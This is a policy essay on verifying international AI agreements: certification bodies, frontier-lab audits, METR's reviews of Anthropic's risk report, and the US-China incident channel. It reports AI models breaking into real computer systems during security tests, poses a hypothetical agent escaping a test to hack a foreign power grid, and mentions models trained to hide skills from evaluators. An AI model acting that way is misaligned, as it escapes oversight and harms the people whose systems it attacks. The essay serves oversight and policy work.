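| International body | ICAO | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
| What its auditors examine | How a state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services | Whether a state meets IMO standards | Whether laws against money laundering exist and work, judged by 11 outcomes |
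| Possible cost of a bad result | Other countries refuse the state's airlines | Foreign ports delay, detain or turn away its ships | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list |

These costs can be substantial. After the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP.

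The evidence that the systems achieve their aims is weaker. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The increase mostly shows that countries passed the required laws. Nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know how much of it the laws prevented. An AI certifier could have the same problem if a country passed a strong law but its regulator did little to enforce it.

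They point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft and navigation also improved enormously in those 75 years, so we can't tell from these figures how much ICAO's audits contributed.

Politics can affect the results too. FATF kept Pakistan on its grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept it there. His claim does not prove that the assessment was wrong, but Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether Washington would use an AI list in the same way.

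AI would also be harder to stop at the border than a foreign aircraft, which has to land somewhere and is registered in a country officials can identify. A customs officer looking at an imported car cannot tell which AI model helped design the brakes. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. Importers could demand records of the models a supplier used, but someone would have to verify those records. Governments might also have to show under international trade law that their restrictions were necessary.

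The penalty would work best against countries that depend on foreign markets, and most of those countries are not building frontier AI. The United States and China could more easily withstand being shut out. American export controls already deny China the best chips, so it would lose less.

### An "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that an international agency like the IAEA should inspect the most advanced AI projects directly. Trager and colleagues doubt that IAEA-style inspections would suit the leading AI powers, and consider the UN Security Council too slow and political. Under their plan, the national regulator would stand between the companies and the international body, so that fewer secrets would leave the country.

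The firewall would also help a government hide violations. If nine in ten certified regulators were honest and caught 80 per cent of the companies that broke the rules, while the dishonest ones caught none, regulators would catch 72 per cent overall. But if a government had ordered the forbidden work itself, its regulator would report nothing, and IAIO examiners who saw only the regulator's files would have little chance of noticing. Certification is therefore better suited to detecting reckless companies and weak regulators than a state that cheats on purpose.

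Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, combined the two approaches in a 2025 paper that proposed four institutions. National regulators would oversee frontier AI, and an "IAEA for AI" would monitor the regulators and harmonize their rules. An "NPT for AI" would control access to chips. The fourth institution, a partnership of governments and companies led by the United States and limited to its allies, would develop frontier AI. The first three might reassure China, but the fourth would make their neutrality harder to believe.

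*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a network of national AI safety institutes instead of a single agency. The institutes would oversee audits of each large developer's models, security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Several countries already have such institutes, so the network could start sooner than a single agency, but its rulings would be effective only if a government allowed foreign institutes to pause development at its own companies.

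### What a company audit has to establish

All of these plans require someone to audit the companies, and auditors must first know which models exist, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable was an internal model called Model 2, slightly stronger overall than anything Anthropic had released.

The auditors must then confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, which attestation could help to prove. They also need a way to check that the company has handed over all the relevant records. Honest companies can miss some, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In August, while collecting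 transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

METR's request for records exposed the gap even though METR had not detected anything itself, which is a good argument for outside audits of any kind. The episode also shows how much an auditor depends on the company's own searches, since no outside team could read 481 million transcripts without automated help.

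The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. An AI treaty would need something close to level 4, because a rival government has to account for the possibility of deception.

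The paper also discusses the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors. A strict auditor may lose the client to a lenient one. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy with industrial pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. AI audits would be harder to recheck because they involve more judgement, but a treaty could copy the random assignment and the central fund.

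### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on a central Anthropic claim, that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Anthropic had argued that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that dangerous goals were unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its monitoring would probably catch much of what the tests missed.

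METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

A treaty body could not rely for long on a finding that a model is safe because it is weak, since the finding no longer applies once the company trains a stronger one. METR published its review three months after the date Anthropic's report covered. By then Anthropic had at least one newer internal model, according to the loss figures it released in December.

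Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders therefore know from METR that someone who read only the public version would be too confident in the monitoring. But they cannot examine the examples or judge how serious they are, so a foreign government would have to rely on METR's judgment.

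Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the same document, about the danger of AI speeding up research. METR had better terms for this review than for the previous one.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report only | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
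| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any of it | Could redact non-public information |
| What happened | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's comments | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| METR's judgement | Risk probably low, but the report was inadequate to rule out misalignment | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

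METR could also reveal whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted text. Allowing an auditor to disclose this puts very little burden on the company, and without it readers cannot tell whether an audit was censored.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to go further and give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Financial auditors with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

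METR's record partly counters the charge that it is too friendly. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The October review was also critical. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR could publish its doubts, but it could not make Anthropic change its monitoring, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

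### The White House timetable

The US government wants each of the six companies that signed its September 2026 accord on AI (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to have an outside auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

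The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Under the timetable, companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. They are to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without settled criteria.

Foreign governments would have little reason to trust these audits as they stand. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force that agreed on the dates. His role may help if auditors need classified information, but Chinese officials are unlikely to see the process as neutral. They would also want to know what the auditors saw and what the companies or the government removed from the results.

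The US government could make the audits more convincing without admitting foreign inspectors. It could require every auditor to publish its terms of access and payment, along with a statement like METR's about redactions. An international body could also accredit the auditors, as happens in forestry, where more than 40 organisations certify that companies manage forests responsibly and a separate body checks the certifiers. If China set up similar audits, each government could choose firms from the accredited list to examine the other's companies.

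### The Council of Europe's reports

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, relies on much weaker evidence. Its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done to carry out the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Parties must also have a domestic oversight body. The convention has no international inspectors, certificates or trade penalties.

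Such reports can spread good practice and help campaigners hold a government to what it has said. But governments can leave out whatever they want to hide, as they can in their annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the IAIO proposal, by contrast, examiners would check a government's account, and the country would lose trade if they found problems.

### Capture, poorer states and military exemptions

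Certifiers and regulators could come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. The risk is high in AI because a few companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Two of the twelve contributors to the IAIO proposal worked for Microsoft, which would probably need a licence. Trager and colleagues suggest giving board seats to civil society and to states without frontier AI. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets the forestry standards, gives equal votes to environmental, social and economic groups. Balanced voting makes it harder for companies to write the rules, but it does not reduce their advantage in expertise.

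Countries would also apply the same standards unevenly. The US aviation regulator deals with this by running its own assessments of foreign regulators alongside ICAO's. An AI power could do the same, and might prefer to if its standards relied on technical knowledge it did not want to share. However, a second assessment gives politicians another chance to interfere, which is partly why the international body for electrical standards forbids its members to repeat one another's tests. Because trust is low in AI, the United States and China would probably insist on their own assessments anyway.

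Poorer states might lose trade for failing to meet standards that richer ones wrote. The IAIO's monitoring service would reduce the cost of joining, and the Kyrgyz case shows that such help can be practical. But a country that relied on the service would let an international body examine its companies, while the leading AI states kept theirs behind the firewall. The poorest countries would therefore be inspected most closely, although they are the least likely to build a dangerous model.

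Exempting military systems is the most serious weakness for a treaty between rivals. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, and that the rules for those areas are often unpublished. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule exists. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

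Trager and colleagues reply that civilian rules can begin sooner, would indirectly influence military AI because civilian and military systems share much of their technology, and would give governments practice with monitoring. These are reasonable grounds for starting with civilian companies, but a government that wanted to break a limit could transfer the training run to its defence ministry. Its civilian regulator could then truthfully report that every licensed company had obeyed the rules.

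## The US-China AI dialogue and other steps before a treaty

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. These are confidence-building measures, and neither government accepted limits on its AI development or inspections of it.

US and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, thinks the meeting made AI a standing item on the two governments' agenda. But Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, points out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that two years passed without another official session.

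Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of a US-China dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, mentioned it first, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* (2026). The Chinese statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date or agenda.

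### One agreement, two official texts

The leaders went further in Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of outcomes, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version.

| | Chinese text | White House text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
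| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| New communication channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used only "AI". The Trump administration uses both terms for the same technology. In a treaty, though, the choice of word could matter a great deal, because there would be nothing yet to report through a channel reserved for superintelligence as MIRI's draft defines it.

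The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the countries should combine their strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

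On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of this meeting differ more. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement or the incident channel. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as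 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Xinhua report describes a separate session of the AI dialogue, which was due that month.

Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An air-defence system that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work. A rival would also struggle to check compliance, because a missile launched by software looks the same from outside as one launched by an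 officer.

In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower promise, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Both governments included this promise in their published accounts.

### What an incident channel has to get right

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a security test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators trace the break-in to the United States but cannot tell whether the US government ordered it. A quick warning from the US government, with the times of the intrusion and the IP addresses the agent used, would give them an account to check against their own records.

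How far they should believe the warning depends on how often a guilty government would send one. Say Chinese officials begin by thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and to send a false one to cover 30 per cent of attacks. (All these numbers are invented.) If a warning arrives, the chance that the break-in was an accident rises to

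0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 per cent.

If no warning arrives, the chance falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5 per cent. But if Washington would also send a warning after 90 per cent of its attacks, Beijing would learn nothing from the message, and the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

So the channel is useful only if lying through it is difficult or damaging to the liar. Checkable details help, as does a right to ask the engineers involved follow-up questions. The calculation also shows that silence becomes suspicious once a channel exists, which is dangerous when the cause is innocent, such as a broken line or a company that has not told its own government. Each government would need a law requiring its companies to report incidents quickly, though no law could make a company report sooner a break-in it had missed, as Anthropic did.

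The public agreement leaves most of this open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. According to Stan, American officials proposed alerts before the summit for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That is a poor trigger because each government would decide for itself what counts, and officials might argue about it for days.

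A better trigger would be an observable event, such as an AI system acting without permission on computers in the other country. The theft of an advanced model's weights is another candidate, but governments would be more reluctant to report it because a rival would learn that the valuable weights were no longer secure.

Public statements also don't specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Negotiators could require a short first notice within hours, even if the facts were incomplete, and a fuller report days later. They could also set a deadline for acknowledging messages, so that a government couldn't pretend it hadn't yet read an awkward warning.

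### The hotline and the warships

Some people have likened the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teletype link. It carried written messages, which gave translators time to get the words right. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the direct link, and operators at each end tested it every hour.

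The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and told Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow did not have to rely entirely on his word.

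The hotline was less useful when one side wanted to mislead. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev replied with the false explanation that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader.

The record between the United States and China is more discouraging, because calls have sometimes gone unanswered. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and the US ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would speak to him. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The governments had telephone links by then, but neither was obliged to answer. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication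 as soon as possible, according to Xinhua.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, addressed a more routine danger. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of each other and could not point guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. Each navy had to give notice of dangerous exercises on the high seas. Naval attachés passed on information about collisions, and officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents.

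By 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, was saying incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" that year. Some of the improvement may have come from better relations in the 1970s, but the annual meetings continued after relations worsened. The agreement could not settle deeper disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

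The naval agreement is probably the better model for AI. It barred captains from specific acts and gave specialists a regular chance to complain before small incidents built up into a crisis. The AI dialogue could do the same if engineers from both countries held a yearly review of every alert. Evidence would be harder to get, though, because the records of an AI accident may be only on one company's servers, whereas both crews can see and photograph a near-collision.

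Even talks of this kind need protection from political disputes. China and the United States had a similar forum for maritime safety, but in August 2022 Beijing cancelled its meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024. Another dispute over Taiwan or computer chips could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way.

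### Research that rivals can share

An incident channel deals with accidents, but if the two countries later want limits, they will also need verification methods that both trust, and those take years to develop. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international AI safety, published a paper on verification by 12 Chinese and Western researchers. Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation and examine how broad goals can become "concrete, checkable claims".

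The promise about military AI shows why this step is needed, because "humans stay in charge" is too vague for an inspector to check. A more useful claim would be that a particular command system cannot send a launch order until two officers have signed it with their own cryptographic keys.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to verify such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They don't use the launch system as an example, but the same methods could apply to it. Auditors might interview the officers and read the logs. A cryptographic proof could show that two authorised keys had signed an order without revealing the order. Equipment on the system's outgoing cables could block or record any order without signatures. The auditors might miss a hidden system, and the proof would show only that someone used the keys, not that an officer had thought about the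 decision. Combining methods would leave fewer gaps.

The paper also discusses what would make both countries trust joint research on these methods, and calls for more contact with governments and industry. This contact is badly needed because Western organisations run the hardware pilots in American and European data centres, and Chinese officials have little reason to accept equipment that their engineers have never tried to break.

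Joint research carries its own risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether working together on a topic could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

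An incident-reporting protocol is a good example of something safe to share, because it does not make anyone's models more capable. A method for checking chips is also fairly safe to share, although a partner who helped design it might learn how to defeat it or plant a flaw in it.

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices needs more care, because only some information about a given test may be safe to share. American evaluators could safely explain how they keep test questions out of a model's training data. But sharing the questions from a test of hacking ability would reveal which skills worry them, and a Chinese developer could train a model to have those skills or to hide them.

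### Employees, Paris and the United Nations

Pressure for stronger measures has come partly from inside the AI industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) comes from a group of employees that includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

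The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a pause possible, but they did not ask for a pause itself. The statement contains no limit, timetable or inspection scheme, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign. Some wanted more, including John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who wrote that companies should start designing these tools before the government gets involved. OpenAI's later proposal for agreed limits was a step in that direction.

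The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, contains slightly more about verification. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to have AI systems tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets signatories decide when to skip a test. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts could still be useful practice, since companies would learn what to report and how quickly.

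Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would go well beyond anything the US and China have accepted. But Guterres cannot compel any state to accept it, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, long before the deadline. The US position is also close to the opposite of his. Kratsios rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control", and the US has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

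### Small steps or empty talks

Optimists think that shared danger gives the two powers enough reason to cooperate while they compete. Xiao argues that accidents involving frontier models are becoming more common, and that leading developers in both countries now speak openly about preparing for human-level AI. Xiao does not expect dialogue to end the rivalry, but hopes it can manage common risks, build technical confidence and keep competition from causing a crisis. Fudan University (2026) likewise calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw value in the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

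Sceptics can point out that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubt whether the détente can survive the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal.

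The chip controls give Washington something to offer in treaty negotiations, since it could relax them in return for inspections. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, which weakens any future chip count. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they could buy under licence.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, take a position between the two camps. They want a modest exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems, with no negotiated limits. The talks would not cover export controls. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts, so that the talks do not stall as they did in Geneva. They would consider a useful exchange between engineers a success in itself.

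Their plan is realistic about what both governments will accept today. But sharing good practice requires little sacrifice, so it reveals little about whether a government would keep a more demanding promise. Wagman thinks restraint is rational only when each side is confident of the other's. Someone who agrees would want to see a government make some sacrifice, such as reporting an embarrassing accident to a rival or letting the rival's engineers attack a monitoring device before anyone installs it.

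Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish a definition of an AI incident and a deadline for answering an alert without either country giving up any chips. Each government would then have made at least one AI promise specific enough for the other to tell if it was broken.
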